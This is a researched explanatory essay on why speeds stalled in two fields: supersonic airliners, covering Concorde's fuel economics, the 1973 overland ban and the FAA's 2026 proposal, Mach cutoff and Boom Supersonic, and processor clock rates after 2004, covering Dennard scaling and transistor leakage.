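The Breguet range equation shows how much fuel this took. Multiplying (V/c) × (L/D) by the payload's share of total weight gives how many pounds of payload one pound of fuel carries for one nautical mile. For the 747, the table uses the speed from the aircraft data sheet *B741* and the fuel consumption of the General Electric CF6-50, an engine closely related to those on some early 747s.

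| | Concorde | Early Boeing 747 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed, V (knots) | 1,177 | 500 |
| Specific fuel consumption, c (pounds of fuel per hour per pound of thrust) | 1.195 | 0.63 |
| Lift-to-drag ratio, L/D | 7.5 | 17 |
| (V/c) × (L/D) (nautical miles) | 7,390 | 13,490 |
| Payload as a share of takeoff weight | 6.25% | 20% |
| Payload carried one nautical mile per pound of fuel (pounds) | 460 | 2,700 |

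By this measure, Concorde needed 5.8 times as much fuel to move the same payload. Published lift-to-drag ratios range from about 7 to 7.5 for Concorde and from 15.3 to 17.7 for early 747s, which puts the fuel multiple between 5.3 and 6.5.

Concorde's engines were about a quarter more efficient per mile than the 747's. They burned almost twice as much fuel per hour for each pound of thrust, but the aircraft covered 2.35 times the distance in that hour. Concorde's higher fuel use came from its lower lift-to-drag ratio, which increased fuel use by a factor of 2.3, and its small payload, which increased it by a factor of 3.2. The more efficient engines offset only a little of that increase.

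A formula from Dietrich Küchemann, one of the slender delta's inventors, helps explain why engineers had hoped for better. He estimated the best achievable lift-to-drag ratio at Mach number M as 4(M + 3)/M, which gives 18 at Mach 0.85 and 10 at Mach 2. Multiplying this ratio by M to account for speed gives 4(M + 3), which rises with speed. A Mach 2 airliner could therefore have used less fuel per mile than a subsonic one of the same weight, if its engines had burned no more fuel per hour for each pound of thrust. But Concorde's lift-to-drag ratio fell short of Küchemann's estimate, and its competitors gained high-bypass engines that burned less fuel per hour for each pound of thrust.

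The result of 5.8 agrees, though partly by coincidence, with a published estimate that supersonic travel takes five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as subsonic travel. *Environmental performance of emerging supersonic transport aircraft* (Kharina, MacDonald and Rutherford, 2018) compares a modelled 55-seat Mach 2.2 airliner with modern subsonic jets. Its results ranged from three to nine times, depending on the route and the type of seat.

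Concorde compares better with the 747 per seat than per pound of payload, because much of a 747's payload can be freight. At takeoff, Concorde weighed 4,000 pounds for each of its 100 seats, while a 747 with 420 seats weighed about 1,700 pounds per seat. The calculation then gives Concorde 4.3 times the 747's fuel use per seat. Figures from the 1970s for full aircraft give a smaller ratio of 2.9, with Concorde at 15.8 passenger-miles per gallon and the 747 at 46.4.

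### The Boeing 2707 and the Tu-144

President Kennedy announced the American programme in June 1963, just after Pan American reserved six Concordes. The FAA asked for a range of 4,000 miles, a payload of 30,000 pounds and a speed of at least Mach 2.2. Boeing won the competition at the end of 1966 with a wing that would swing out for takeoff and fold back for cruising. The wing was meant to suit both slow and fast flight, but the aircraft kept getting heavier. Extra weight required larger engines or wings, which added more weight, until the design could no longer cross the Atlantic. Boeing switched to a fixed wing in October 1968.

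Robert McNamara, the defense secretary, led a committee that advised the president on the programme. He thought that only a profitable airliner would justify the money and that this one would never make a profit. He also knew about the troubles of the A-12, a secret spy plane that preceded the SR-71. It had needed 66 flights to get from Mach 2 to Mach 3, and heat destroyed its wiring the first time it cruised at Mach 3.1. McNamara sought to delay the programme in the hope that the technology would improve.

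Many economists were sceptical too, including Milton Friedman, Kenneth Arrow, Paul Samuelson and Robert Solow. Critics of the programme noticed that Boeing had paid for the entire development of the 747 but objected to paying a quarter of the cost of the 2707. This suggested that Boeing itself doubted there was a market for the aircraft.

In late 1969 the government told Boeing to make the 2707 12 decibels quieter, which meant a heavier engine and wing. Engineers then expected the aircraft to weigh 100,000 pounds more than a 747, cost twice as much and carry two-thirds as many passengers. Boeing replied that it no longer planned to put it into production. Congress stopped the funding only later, in 1971, after environmental campaigners had turned the programme into a national issue.

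The Soviet Union had less need to worry about profit and had long distances to cover within its own borders. Its Tu-144 first flew in December 1968, a few months before Concorde. It needed afterburners throughout the cruise, which at first limited its range to about 1,600 miles. The cabin was so noisy that passengers passed notes to talk. According to Kharina and colleagues, the fleet made only 102 commercial flights before its withdrawal in 1978. A senior official at Aeroflot, the state airline, later said that the aircraft had become too expensive to run.

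### Concorde in service

Air France and British Airways, BOAC's successor, began Concorde flights in January 1976. Owen writes that their governments in effect gave them seven aircraft each for free. Both airlines still lost money on Concorde in nearly all of the first five years, even without counting depreciation, the share of the purchase cost charged to each year. London to New York was the only profitable route.

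British Airways had planned to fly each Concorde 7.5 hours a day but managed an average of 2.6. This undermined the argument from 1959 that a fast aircraft would recover its cost by making more trips. Concorde cost about twice as much as a 747. Per hour of flight, its 100 seats at 1,177 knots produced 56% as many seat-miles as the 747's 420 seats at 500 knots. If both aircraft had flown 7.5 hours a day, each seat-mile on Concorde would have had to cover 3.6 times as much purchase cost as one on the 747. With Concorde flying 2.6 hours and the 747 still flying 7.5, it would have had to cover about ten times as much.

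In 1979 the British government let British Airways write off the purchase cost of its Concordes in exchange for 80% of any future surplus, but no surplus appeared. In 1984 the airline bought the stock of spare parts for £16.5 million, took over the support costs and was released from the agreement. It then made Concorde profitable by concentrating on the New York route, raising fares and cutting overheads. A transatlantic round trip eventually cost $10,000 to $12,000, according to AVweb. Even so, most Concorde flights were half-empty, as National Geographic's *Supersonic Flight Didn’t End With Concorde. It’s (Quietly) Coming Back* (2026) reports.

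That profit shows that enough people would pay to cover the running costs of a small fleet the airline already had, but not that they would also have paid for the aircraft. Owen puts the cost of the programme at over £1,700 million, ten times the 1962 estimate, although inflation and devaluation explain part of the increase. The total comes to more than £100 million for each of the 16 production aircraft.

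An Air France Concorde crashed after taking off from Paris on 25 July 2000, killing all 109 people on board and four on the ground. Concorde passenger flights resumed in November 2001, when demand for air travel was low after the September 11 attacks. Air France wanted to stop flying Concorde, which would have nearly doubled British Airways' maintenance and parts costs, and the manufacturer declined to keep supporting the aircraft. British Airways made its last commercial Concorde flight on 24 October 2003, although it had expected the aircraft's structure to last until at least 2006.

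### Could the market have matured?

Some people think supersonic travel was too expensive. Others think it could have become viable if governments had allowed it over land and fuel had stayed cheap. In their view, larger sales would have paid for better aircraft, as they did for subsonic jets.

The loss of overland routes certainly hurt Concorde. Many cities lie far from the sea, and the aircraft had to slow down over land to avoid causing a sonic boom, but its wing was inefficient at lower speeds. *The Supersonic Conundrum* gives Concorde's best subsonic lift-to-drag ratio as less than 11.5, compared with 19 for an Airbus A380. A contributor to *Posts about "Fuel Burn"*, an archive of online discussions, says that Concorde flew about as far on a given amount of fuel at Mach 0.93 as at Mach 2. Slowing down over land therefore saved little fuel per mile, and left Concorde flying little faster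 than a 747.

The timing of the airlines' withdrawals weakens the case that the oil shock caused them. United Airlines gave up its options to buy Concorde in October 1972, and Pan American and TWA did so on 31 January 1973. American, Eastern, Continental, Braniff, Lufthansa and Qantas had followed by the end of June 1973, but the oil embargo did not begin until that October. Most of these airlines also withdrew before the United States formally banned civil supersonic flight over land in spring 1973, but they had seen the ban coming for years, so the timing is weaker evidence about the effect of noise rules.

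Expensive fuel then hurt an aircraft that already had few buyers. Suppose Concorde used four times as much fuel per seat as its competitors and all its other costs per seat were the same. If fuel made up 20% of a subsonic airline's costs, a seat on Concorde would cost 60% more to provide. If fuel made up 45%, as it did for some airlines after the price rises of the 1970s, the seat would cost 135% more. Concorde would therefore have cost much more per seat even with cheap fuel, and its other costs were in fact higher too.

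The Tu-144 also suggests that overland routes would not have been enough to make supersonic airliners succeed. Its passenger service flew over land, from Moscow to Alma-Ata in Kazakhstan, and still failed. But the Tu-144 was a much worse aircraft than Concorde, so its failure is weak evidence about how a good supersonic airliner would have done on overland routes.

NASA's High-Speed Research programme was a better test because it ran in the 1990s, when fuel was cheap again. With Boeing, McDonnell Douglas and two engine makers, NASA developed technology for an airliner that would carry 300 passengers 5,000 miles at Mach 2.4 and compete on cost with subsonic aircraft. Its planners believed that ocean routes alone could provide a large enough market. The researchers made progress on engines and materials, and found that they could meet the airport noise limits in force when the programme began,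 but the limits would probably be too strict for the engines by the time such an aircraft could enter service. The researchers also struggled to match the cost per seat of subsonic airliners, which had kept improving. NASA ended the programme in 1999.

Concorde never had a second generation. Many in the industry had seen it as a first attempt, and its makers planned an improved version with larger engines that would not need afterburners for takeoff. The *Concorde* essay estimates that this version could just about have linked Germany and Italy with New York, but says it "still looks marginal". Britain and France stopped trying to sell Concordes in 1979 and destroyed the tooling, so nobody found out what further development would have achieved. Early jets had also been noisy and burned a lot of fuel, and decades of sales paid for their improvement.

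Estimates for new designs suggest that a second generation of supersonic airliners would have been more fuel-efficient, but not enough to match subsonic aircraft. Kharina and colleagues modelled Boom Supersonic's design, assuming a modern engine without afterburners and accepting most of the startup's performance claims. They still estimated that it would burn five to seven times as much fuel per passenger as subsonic aircraft, which had also improved. According to an assessment for ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, new supersonic aircraft are expected to emit more than three times as much carbon dioxide per passenger-kilometre as subsonic ones.

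Regulation still affects how many supersonic aircraft airlines could use. ICCT, a transport emissions research group, estimated in *Environmental Limits on Supersonic Aircraft in 2035* (2022) that noise and climate constraints would shrink the potential market by 95 to 100%. If airlines had to obey restrictions on supersonic flight over land, they could make a profit only in the paper's most optimistic economic case. Lifting those restrictions could create a market for some supersonic aircraft, but they would still burn seven to nine times as much fuel per seat-kilometre as subsonic ones, and passengers would have to value the time saved enough to pay for that fuel.

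## The ban on supersonic flight over land and its proposed repeal

Since 1973, civil aircraft have needed special permission to fly faster than sound over the United States. In July 2026 the FAA proposed lifting this ban only for flights whose sonic booms do not reach the ground. Airliners could then cruise over land at up to about Mach 1.15, which would save about an hour from coast to coast. The change would partly test whether the law kept airliners subsonic. So far, the lack of a suitable engine and the cost of developing one look like at least as large an obstacle.

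### How a sonic boom forms

A moving aircraft disturbs the air, and the disturbances spread outwards at the speed of sound. An aircraft flying faster than sound outruns them, and they pile up into shock waves that trail behind it in a cone. The angle μ between the cone and the flight path satisfies sin μ = 1/M, where M is the Mach number. The angle is 30 degrees at Mach 2 and about 60 degrees at Mach 1.15.

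The nose, wings and tail each produce shocks. Stronger shocks travel slightly faster than weaker ones, so on the long way down they usually merge into two, one at the front and one at the back. On the ground, the air pressure jumps, falls steadily to below its normal level and then jumps back, which people hear as a double bang. Each jump takes about 3 to 6 thousandths of a second, according to the FAA's *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026), which sets out the proposed repeal.

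Overpressure, the rise above normal air pressure, is the usual measure of a boom's strength. Concorde's boom had an overpressure of about 2 pounds per square foot, only a thousandth of normal air pressure. A person walking down 26 feet of stairs experiences the same change, but the boom startles people because the change is sudden.

An aircraft trails a cone of shock waves over the ground for as long as it stays supersonic, so everyone near the route hears a boom, not just people near the point where it passed Mach 1. By a common rule of thumb, the affected strip is a mile wide for every 1,000 feet of altitude. A flight from New York to Los Angeles at 50,000 feet would expose about 120,000 square miles to the boom.

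### Public tests and the 1973 ban

In 1961 and 1962 the US Air Force flew supersonic bombers over St. Louis to see how people would react. About a third of the residents interviewed said the booms annoyed them, but fewer than 1% made a formal complaint. In 1964 the FAA organised a more demanding test over Oklahoma City, in which military aircraft produced 1,253 booms in six months (BNN Bloomberg, *Supersonic flight is making a comeback decades after the Concorde*, 2026). Early in the test, about 90% of residents told interviewers from the National Opinion Research Center that they could live with eight booms a day. By the end, 73% said they could and about a quarter said they could not.

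Most people in both cities could tolerate the booms, but regular supersonic flights would have exposed much of the country to them. If a quarter of the people under the routes had objected, there would have been a very large number of opponents. Tolerance in Oklahoma City also fell as the test went on, so there was little reason to expect that people would get used to the noise.

The FAA issued the ban in March 1973, stating that it wanted to protect the public from sonic booms and did not object to supersonic speed as such. Researchers had been unable to identify an acceptable level of boom, and operators could not reliably control how much of it reached the ground, so the agency banned any speed above Mach 1. It also noted that aircraft might one day fly supersonically without a boom reaching the ground. In 1978 it extended the rule to aircraft approaching from abroad, because people on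 the coast could hear booms from flights still over the ocean.

### What the FAA proposed in 2026

President Trump signed Executive Order 14304, "Leading the World in Supersonic Flight", on 6 June 2025. It directed the FAA to repeal the ban by 3 December 2025, according to the law firm briefing Greenberg Traurig's *FAA Proposes New Framework for Supersonic Overland Flight*. The FAA missed that date and published its proposal on 2 July 2026. The proposal would replace the speed limit with a limit on the boom. An operator, such as an airline, could exceed Mach 1 over land under these conditions:

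- The overpressure at the ground never exceeds 0.11 pounds per square foot.
- The operator first shows the FAA, by measurement, modelling or another approved method, that its flights can stay within this cap. The cap also covers secondary booms, which reach the ground after bending back down from the upper atmosphere.
- The operator has a way of staying within the cap on every flight. The FAA may ask it to specify its source of weather data, its model of how booms travel and its method of controlling speed.
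- The operator follows any further conditions that the FAA attaches to its approval.

Under the proposal, approval would cover all of an operator's flights with a given type of aircraft. Today's special permissions each cover a single aircraft in a limited test area, and the FAA has issued only four. The proposal leaves out focus booms, the louder but brief booms that aircraft cause when they accelerate or turn sharply.

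The cap is about a twentieth of Concorde's overpressure. The FAA based it on two studies, one of NASA flights designed to keep booms off the ground and one of secondary booms from Concorde in New England. The agency concluded that at or below 0.11 pounds per square foot, only faint rumbling and secondary booms too weak to hear remained. It still lacked the data to set an acceptable level of boom, so it did not derive the cap from surveys of what people will tolerate. The proposal therefore has the same aim as the 1973 rule, to keep booms off the ground altogether, but it would let operators show that a particular supersonic flight meets that aim.

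Experts disagree about whether a pressure cap is the right measure. William Crossley of Purdue University told Aerospace America that pressure alone does not determine how annoying a sound is, and that a limit in decibels adjusted for human hearing might work better. Victor Sparrow, an acoustics professor at Pennsylvania State University, thought the cap would probably protect the public until better data arrived. The disagreement is less important with a cap this low, but it would matter more if regulators later allowed audible booms, because two booms with the same overpressure can differ greatly in loudness.

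Supersonic engines are loud at takeoff, but the FAA has not yet set takeoff and landing noise limits for new supersonic aircraft, which it left for a second rule. The agency said it did not expect anyone to apply to certify a new aircraft design on the basis of the first rule alone. The executive order requires final noise standards for both airports and cruising flight by 6 June 2027.

Public comments on the first rule closed on 17 August 2026. Neither rule had been reported as final by early December, so the 1973 ban apparently remained in force. BNN Bloomberg reported that the FAA hoped to finalise the new standards by mid-2027.

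The House of Representatives passed its version of the Supersonic Aviation Modernization Act on 24 March 2026, and a Senate committee approved a similar bill on 22 July. Both would require the FAA to lift the ban within a year, and the House version would also require a noise standard by 1 April 2027, Greenberg Traurig reports. No Senate vote had been reported by early December. If the bill does not pass before this Congress ends in January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

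### Mach cutoff

The FAA expects the first operators to meet the cap with a technique called Mach cutoff, in which the atmosphere bends the boom away from the ground. Sound travels faster in warm air, and air is usually warmer near the ground. In the standard atmosphere, an engineering reference model, the temperature falls from 15°C at sea level to −56.5°C at cruising altitude, and the speed of sound falls from 340 to 295 metres per second.

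The boom starts out travelling forwards and down. The lower part of the wave is in warmer air and moves faster than the upper part, which swings the wave's path up towards the horizontal. In still air the path follows

a / cos θ = V

where a is the local speed of sound, θ is the angle of the path below the horizontal and V is the aircraft's speed. V stays the same, so as the wave descends and a rises, cos θ must rise too, which means that θ gets smaller. At the height where a equals V, the path is level, and from there it curves back up.

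The shock wave bends back upward before it reaches the ground as long as the aircraft flies slower than the speed of sound at ground level. The highest Mach number an aircraft can fly without the wave reaching the ground is therefore the speed of sound at the ground divided by the speed of sound at cruising altitude, which is 340 m/s divided by 295 m/s, or about 1.15. At Mach 2, the wave starts at 60 degrees below the horizontal and is still descending at 55 degrees when it hits the ground.

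The table compares cruising speeds over the 2,100 nautical miles from New York to Los Angeles, assuming still air and a constant speed.

| Cruising speed | Knots | Flight time | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mach 0.85 | 488 | 4 h 18 min | – |
| Mach 1.15 | 660 | 3 h 11 min | 1 h 7 min |
| Mach 1.7 | 975 | 2 h 9 min | 2 h 9 min |

Flying at Mach cutoff would thus save about half as much time as flying at Mach 1.7. Climbing and descending at subsonic speed would reduce the saving from 67 minutes to about an hour. With the airport waits and 45-minute rides assumed earlier for New York to London, an hour is about an eighth of the door-to-door journey.

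The real limit varies with the weather and the terrain. Over land a mile above sea level, the air at the surface is colder and the limit falls to about Mach 1.13. Wind matters more, because the aircraft's speed over the ground has to stay below the speed of sound at the surface. A headwind therefore allows a higher Mach number but not a higher ground speed. Boom Supersonic, the startup developing an airliner called Overture, gives a range of Mach 1.1 to 1.3 for this kind of flight. In the standard atmosphere, Mach 1.3 would require a headwind of about 84 knots. A tailwind speeds up an ordinary airliner but does not raise the supersonic aircraft's limit, so a 50-knot tailwind at cruising altitude reduces its ground-speed advantage over an airliner at Mach 0.85 from 36% to 23%.

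Boom tested Mach cutoff over the Mojave Desert with a small demonstrator, the XB-1, which first flew supersonically in January 2025. The pilot held the right speed and altitude by hand, and the company plans to write software to do this on Overture, according to Aerospace America. NASA had already shown that Mach cutoff works, using atmospheric measurements taken near the test flights, but an airline would have to rely on forecasts along a route of thousands of miles. A 10-knot error in the wind forecast shifts the permitted speed by almost Mach 0.02, so pilots would need to stay somewhat below the theoretical limit.

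### Low-boom aircraft and the X-59

NASA's experimental X-59 instead lets its shock waves reach the ground but makes them quieter. Its long, slender shape spreads out the shocks and keeps them from merging into two strong ones. NASA expects people to hear a thump like a car door closing 20 feet away. An airliner built this way could fly faster over land than Mach cutoff allows.

The proposed rule would ban such flights if their overpressure exceeded 0.11 pounds per square foot, no matter how soft the thump sounded. The FAA said it needed more research before deciding whether the design would work for commercial aircraft. It also has no data yet on how communities would react, which the X-59 is meant to provide.

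The X-59 first flew on 28 October 2025, for 67 minutes, reaching 12,000 feet and 230 mph (AIN, *X-59 Heads to Florida as NASA Marks One-year First-flight Anniversary*, 2026). It broke the sound barrier on 5 June 2026, at about Mach 1.1 (Wall, *Going supersonic! NASA's X-59 jet breaks sound barrier for the 1st time*, 2026). A week later it reached the conditions planned for its noise tests, Mach 1.4 at 55,000 feet (Aviation Week, *NASA X-59 Flies At Mach 1.4 ‘Mission Conditions’*, 2026). By late October it had made 41 flights and reached Mach 1.53, and on 18 November NASA took ownership of it from its builder, Lockheed Martin (Ryan, *NASA Takes Ownership of X-59 Supersonic Aircraft*, 2026).

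Next, NASA will measure the X-59's noise over California, and later fly the plane over several communities and survey the residents. This will in effect repeat the Oklahoma City test with a much quieter sound. The surveys may come too late for the final standards due in June 2027, since NASA had not begun the noise measurements by late November 2026. The UN aviation agency ICAO does not expect to finish its own standard for low-boom flight until 2031.

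Boom's founder and chief executive, Blake Scholl, doubts that the X-59 will stay quiet in everyday flying. He told an industry conference in June 2026 that the data he had seen showed the aircraft's noise rising quickly with even small changes in the angle at which the wing meets the air. Scholl is promoting a competing method, Mach cutoff, which also works only under narrow conditions.

### Boom Supersonic

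Overture is designed to carry 60 to 80 passengers at up to Mach 1.7, with first deliveries planned for 2029. Boom forecasts at least 600 routes for it, and United Airlines, American Airlines and Japan Airlines have placed orders. United agreed to buy 15 aircraft if they meet its requirements, with an option for 35 more. Like the options on Concorde, these orders are weak evidence of how many aircraft airlines will buy.

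Boom is developing its own engine, Symphony, and plans to pay for the aircraft by selling Superpower, a gas turbine with the same core, to AI data centres. The core consists of the compressor, the combustion chamber and the turbine that drives the compressor. Each Superpower unit is to generate 42 megawatts, and Boom has $1.2 billion in orders. Scholl said in June that the company had all the money it needed to build the airliner.

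Boom first fired a prototype of the core on 21 November 2026, with about 2,000 sensors attached (Ryan, 2026, *Boom Supersonic Fires Prototype Engine Core for First Time*). The company plans to start delivering the ground turbines in mid-2027. The argument for this plan is that data centres bring in revenue years before any airliner could, and that running the turbines on the ground should reveal faults in the parts they share with the aircraft engine. If Mach cutoff also works in airline service, Overture would save time on overland routes, where Concorde saved very little.

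Some observers doubt both Boom's schedule for Overture and the company's focus. Scott Kirby, United's chief executive, said of the aircraft in an interview released on 28 October, "It's not going to happen in '29." He expected it to take longer, EconoTimes' *United CEO Says Boom Supersonic’s Overture Will Miss Its 2029 Target* (2026) reports. Kirby did not say whether he meant certification or the first passenger flight. Slashdot's *Supersonic Airliner In Doubt As Company Shifts to Powering AI Data Centers* (2026), a summary of an Ars Technica report, describes growing doubts about the 2029 date as the company turns to making turbines.

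Kirby's remark is credible because he runs one of Boom's main customers and has no obvious reason to disparage the aircraft. The state of the engineering also supports it, since in late 2026 Boom had run only the core of its engine and still had to build and certify the complete engine and the airliner. Ground tests of a generator cannot show how the engine will behave at Mach 1.7 or whether it will be quiet enough for airports.

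The turbine orders may not cover the airliner's cost either. If Boom kept a fifth of the $1.2 billion as profit, it would have $240 million. The unfinished Boeing 2707 cost more than three times as much, even before adjusting for inflation since the 1960s. Boom would need many more turbine orders, or other investors. The turbines could also prove to be the better business, which would give Boom less reason to risk building an airliner.

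### Was the law the main obstacle?

If the ban is the reason airliners stayed subsonic, lifting it should lead manufacturers to build supersonic aircraft and airlines to buy them for overland routes. The FAA assumes that five operators will seek to fly supersonically over land within five years, and it knows of two manufacturers developing supersonic passenger aircraft. It estimates that industry will save about $1.6 million in paperwork costs over that period, but it could not quantify the wider benefits or the cost of preventing sonic booms from reaching the ground.

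Airlines placed all of their Overture orders so far while the ban was still in force. The ban also never applied to routes over the open ocean, yet no supersonic airliner has flown them since Concorde. Both facts suggest that cost is a larger obstacle than the ban. Repeal would not remove the fuel penalty that Kharina and colleagues estimated for an earlier, faster version of Boom's design, though Overture's lower speed should reduce it.

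The ban could still have mattered by discouraging investment. A company that expects a ban to last has little reason to spend a decade developing an aircraft for the routes the ban closes, so the past lack of supersonic designs doesn't show that nobody wanted them. A slow response in the first years after repeal wouldn't show that either, because airliners and engines take so long to develop.

The proposed rule is also too narrow to settle the question. If airlines turned down an aircraft limited to Mach 1.15 over land, they might still have bought one that could cross the country at Mach 1.7. Regulators would create a better test if they used the X-59 surveys to set a higher cap. Manufacturers could then offer low-boom airliners that save more time over land, and airlines would have to decide whether passengers would pay for the fuel.

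## Processor clock rates: why they stopped climbing after 2004

Processor speeds stalled more abruptly than aircraft speeds, though no government has banned fast processors. The clock rate of Intel's PC chips rose more than 750-fold between 1979 and 2004, but the fastest desktop chips have gained only about 60% since then. The main cause was heat. Engineers had limited power use by lowering the voltage as they shrank the transistors, and by about 2004 they could not lower it much further. Chipmakers then used the extra transistors to do more work at once, and computing kept getting cheaper, though mainly for tasks that programmers can divide into parts.

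### From 5 MHz to 6.2 GHz

A processor works in steps called cycles, and its clock rate is the number of cycles per second. In each cycle, signals pass through a chain of logic gates, which are small circuits that combine ones and zeros, and the processor stores the results before the next cycle starts. One megahertz (MHz) is a million cycles per second, and one gigahertz (GHz) is a billion.

Intel's first microprocessor, the 4004 of 1971, ran at about 0.7 MHz. Clock rates later rose from 5 MHz for the 8088 in 1979 to 3.8 GHz for the Pentium 4 in 2004 (Gruener, *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip*), doubling every 2.6 years on average. Growth was faster near the end. In February 1999, Intel needed special cooling to show a processor running at just over 1 GHz. *Intel Demos 3.5GHz Pentium 4* (Grevstad, 2001) reports that by August 2001 the company had launched a 2 GHz Pentium 4 and was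 demonstrating a 3.5 GHz prototype.

Intel next planned a 4 GHz chip, which it postponed to early 2005 and then cancelled on 14 October 2004 to speed up work on chips with two processors, or cores. A spokesman gave no specific reason, but an analyst blamed power and heat, according to Semiconductor Digest (2004). Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, apologised for the cancellation at a conference. The company had already dropped Tejas, the planned successor to the Pentium 4, in May. Tom's Hardware's *Larger cache to keep Pentium 4 competitive until arrival of dual-cores* reported that the fastest desktop processors now came from Intel's rival AMD. One of them, the Athlon 64 FX-55, ran at only 2.6 GHz, so clock rate was already a poor guide to performance.

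Intel released the Core i9-14900KS, which reaches 6.2 GHz, in March 2024 (Intel, 2024), and no desktop chip with a higher clock rate appears to have gone on sale since. TechPowerUp's *AMD Zen 6 "Olympic Ridge" CPUs Could Clear 6 GHz* reports that AMD's desktop chips have peaked at 5.7 GHz since 2022. It also relays rumours that Intel's next flagship will reach 5.5 GHz and that AMD's will pass 6 GHz, though another leaker disputes the AMD figure. Comparing the i9's 6.2 GHz with the Pentium 4's 3.8 GHz in 2004 overstates the improvement, because the i9 reaches that speed only when its temperature and power use allow, while 3.8 GHz was the Pentium 4's normal speed. If clock rates had kept growing as they did from 1979 to 2004, processors would now run at about 1,300 GHz.

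As with aircraft, the record speed for processors is higher than the speed in ordinary use. In May 2026 the Chinese overclocker wytiwx, a hobbyist who runs chips beyond their rated speed, briefly ran one core of an Intel processor at 9.206 GHz, beating the previous record by 1%. heise online's *Record clock speed* reports that the attempt used a specially selected chip and liquid helium at minus 269°C.

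### Dennard scaling

For decades, engineers could make transistors smaller, faster and less power-hungry all at once. The power that a chip uses to switch its transistors is

P = aCV²f

- a is the share of the chip's capacitance that switches in an average cycle.
- C is the capacitance, the amount of charge the circuits hold per volt.
- V is the supply voltage.
- f is the clock rate.

Switching a transistor means charging or discharging a tiny capacitor, which takes energy proportional to the capacitance times the square of the voltage (CV²). Multiplying that energy by the number of switches per second gives the power.

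Robert Dennard's team at IBM worked out how to shrink a transistor while keeping its behaviour the same. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) describes dividing every dimension and voltage by the same factor, k. The electric field inside the transistor then stays the same, because the voltage and the distance it acts across shrink together. The team tested this with k = 5, shortening the current-carrying channel from 5 thousandths of a millimetre to 1. When they scaled the measured currents and voltages by five, the two transistors behaved almost identically.

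Lecture slides from the University of Notre Dame derive the effect on power. Capacitance depends on area divided by the thickness of the insulating layer, so it falls by a factor of k. Each transistor switches k times as fast, so the clock rate can rise by k. The power per transistor therefore changes by

(1/k) × (1/k)² × k = 1/k²

But k² times as many transistors fit into the same area, so power per area stays constant. This result, known as Dennard scaling, let chipmakers raise clock rates without extra heat.

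If the voltage stays fixed, the middle term becomes 1 and each transistor uses as much power as before. Each generation fits k² times as many transistors into the same area, so power per unit area also rises by a factor of k². The table shows three generations with k = 1.4, the usual step, which roughly doubles the number of transistors per unit area. All values are relative to the starting point.

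| Generation | Clock rate | Transistors per area | Power per area, voltage falls by k | Power per area, voltage fixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 2.0 | 3.8 | 1.0 | 3.8 |
| 3 | 2.7 | 7.5 | 1.0 | 7.5 |

A 100-watt chip would need about 750 watts after three generations, with no more surface to remove the heat from. *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions* (Dennard, Cai and Kumar, 2006) found the same rate of increase, a fourfold rise over two generations. At a fixed voltage, designers who filled the same area with transistors would have to cut the clock rate by a factor of 1.4 in each generation, not just hold it steady, to keep the power per area constant.

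Real chips had never followed the rule exactly. According to *Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz et al., 2005), designers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts from the early 1980s to the mid-1990s. They could do this because they had just switched to CMOS, a type of circuit that cut a processor's power about tenfold. The voltage then fell roughly in step with transistor size until about 2001. Power per area still rose 30-fold over the whole period, mainly because designers increased clock rates faster than the gates sped up.

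They did this by dividing the work into shorter steps, with fewer gates in each. Kahng (2002) explains in *ITRS-2001 Overview* that clock rates had doubled with each generation, with a factor of 1.4 coming from faster transistors and another 1.4 from shorter steps. The steps could not keep getting shorter, because storing the results takes time in every cycle, and Kahng put the practical minimum at about 14 to 16 gate delays per cycle. Clock rates would therefore have grown more slowly after the early 2000s even if the voltage had kept falling.

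### Why the voltage stopped falling

A transistor turns on when the voltage at its control electrode, the gate, passes a threshold. To stay fast at a lower supply voltage, it needs a lower threshold as well. But a transistor leaks a little current even when it is off, and the leakage grows exponentially as the threshold falls:

leakage is proportional to 10^(−V(th)/S)

V(th) is the threshold voltage, and S is the change in threshold voltage that changes the leakage tenfold. In a conventional transistor, S cannot be smaller than 2.3 times the thermal voltage, which depends only on temperature. At room temperature the thermal voltage is about 26 millivolts, so the minimum S is about 60 millivolts.

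If an ideal transistor has a threshold of 300 millivolts, dividing the threshold by 1.4 lowers it by 86 millivolts and multiplies the leakage by about 27. Doing the same in the next generation lowers it by another 61 millivolts and multiplies the leakage by a further ten. Practical transistors are less sensitive because they run hot and fall short of the ideal. In an example by Horowitz and colleagues, a hundredfold change in leakage takes about 160 millivolts, or 80 for each factor of ten. Leakage in these transistors still grows exponentially as the threshold falls.

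Dennard's team had noted in 1974 that cooling the transistor in proportion to its size would reduce S, but that anyone designing for room temperature had to accept that leakage would not scale. For years the leakage was too small to matter, but in the chips that arrived around 2004, with supply voltages of 1 to 1.2 volts, it had become a significant part of total power. Dennard, Cai and Kumar calculated that lowering the supply and threshold voltages further would increase the total power needed for a given performance.

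Current also leaked through the insulating layer under the gate once that layer was only a few atoms thick. In November 2001, Intel announced a new insulator that cut this leakage by a factor of more than 10,000 (Intel, 2001), and chipmakers began using such materials in 2007. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) gives 2007, rather than 2004, as the year clock rates stopped rising. The new insulator let transistors keep shrinking but did not change the 60-millivolt limit.

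### What chipmakers had forecast

Chipmakers expected much higher clock rates until the stall. In December 2000, Intel said it would build 10 GHz processors within five to ten years (Bekker, 2000, *Intel Keeps Up with Big Blue in Chip Race*). Six months later, Intel (2001) forecast speeds approaching 20 GHz by about 2007. In August 2001, Intel executive Paul Otellini said the Pentium 4 design alone should reach 10 GHz.

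The forecasts in the industry's shared roadmap were more cautious but still far too high. The 2001 edition, which Kahng helped to write, projected clock rates of 4.0 GHz for 2004, 6.7 GHz for 2007, 11.5 GHz for 2010 and 28.8 GHz for 2016. The 2004 figure was nearly right, but no desktop chip on sale has yet reached the 2007 figure.

The engineers who produced these numbers knew that heat was a problem. "Power and heat are the biggest issues for this decade," Gerald Marcyk of Intel said in November 2001. Kahng warned in 2002 that clock rates could no longer double with each generation, and recommended using several slower cores to save power. Dennard's team had described the cause 30 years before clock rates stopped climbing, although some writers on AI cite them as a trend that ended without warning.

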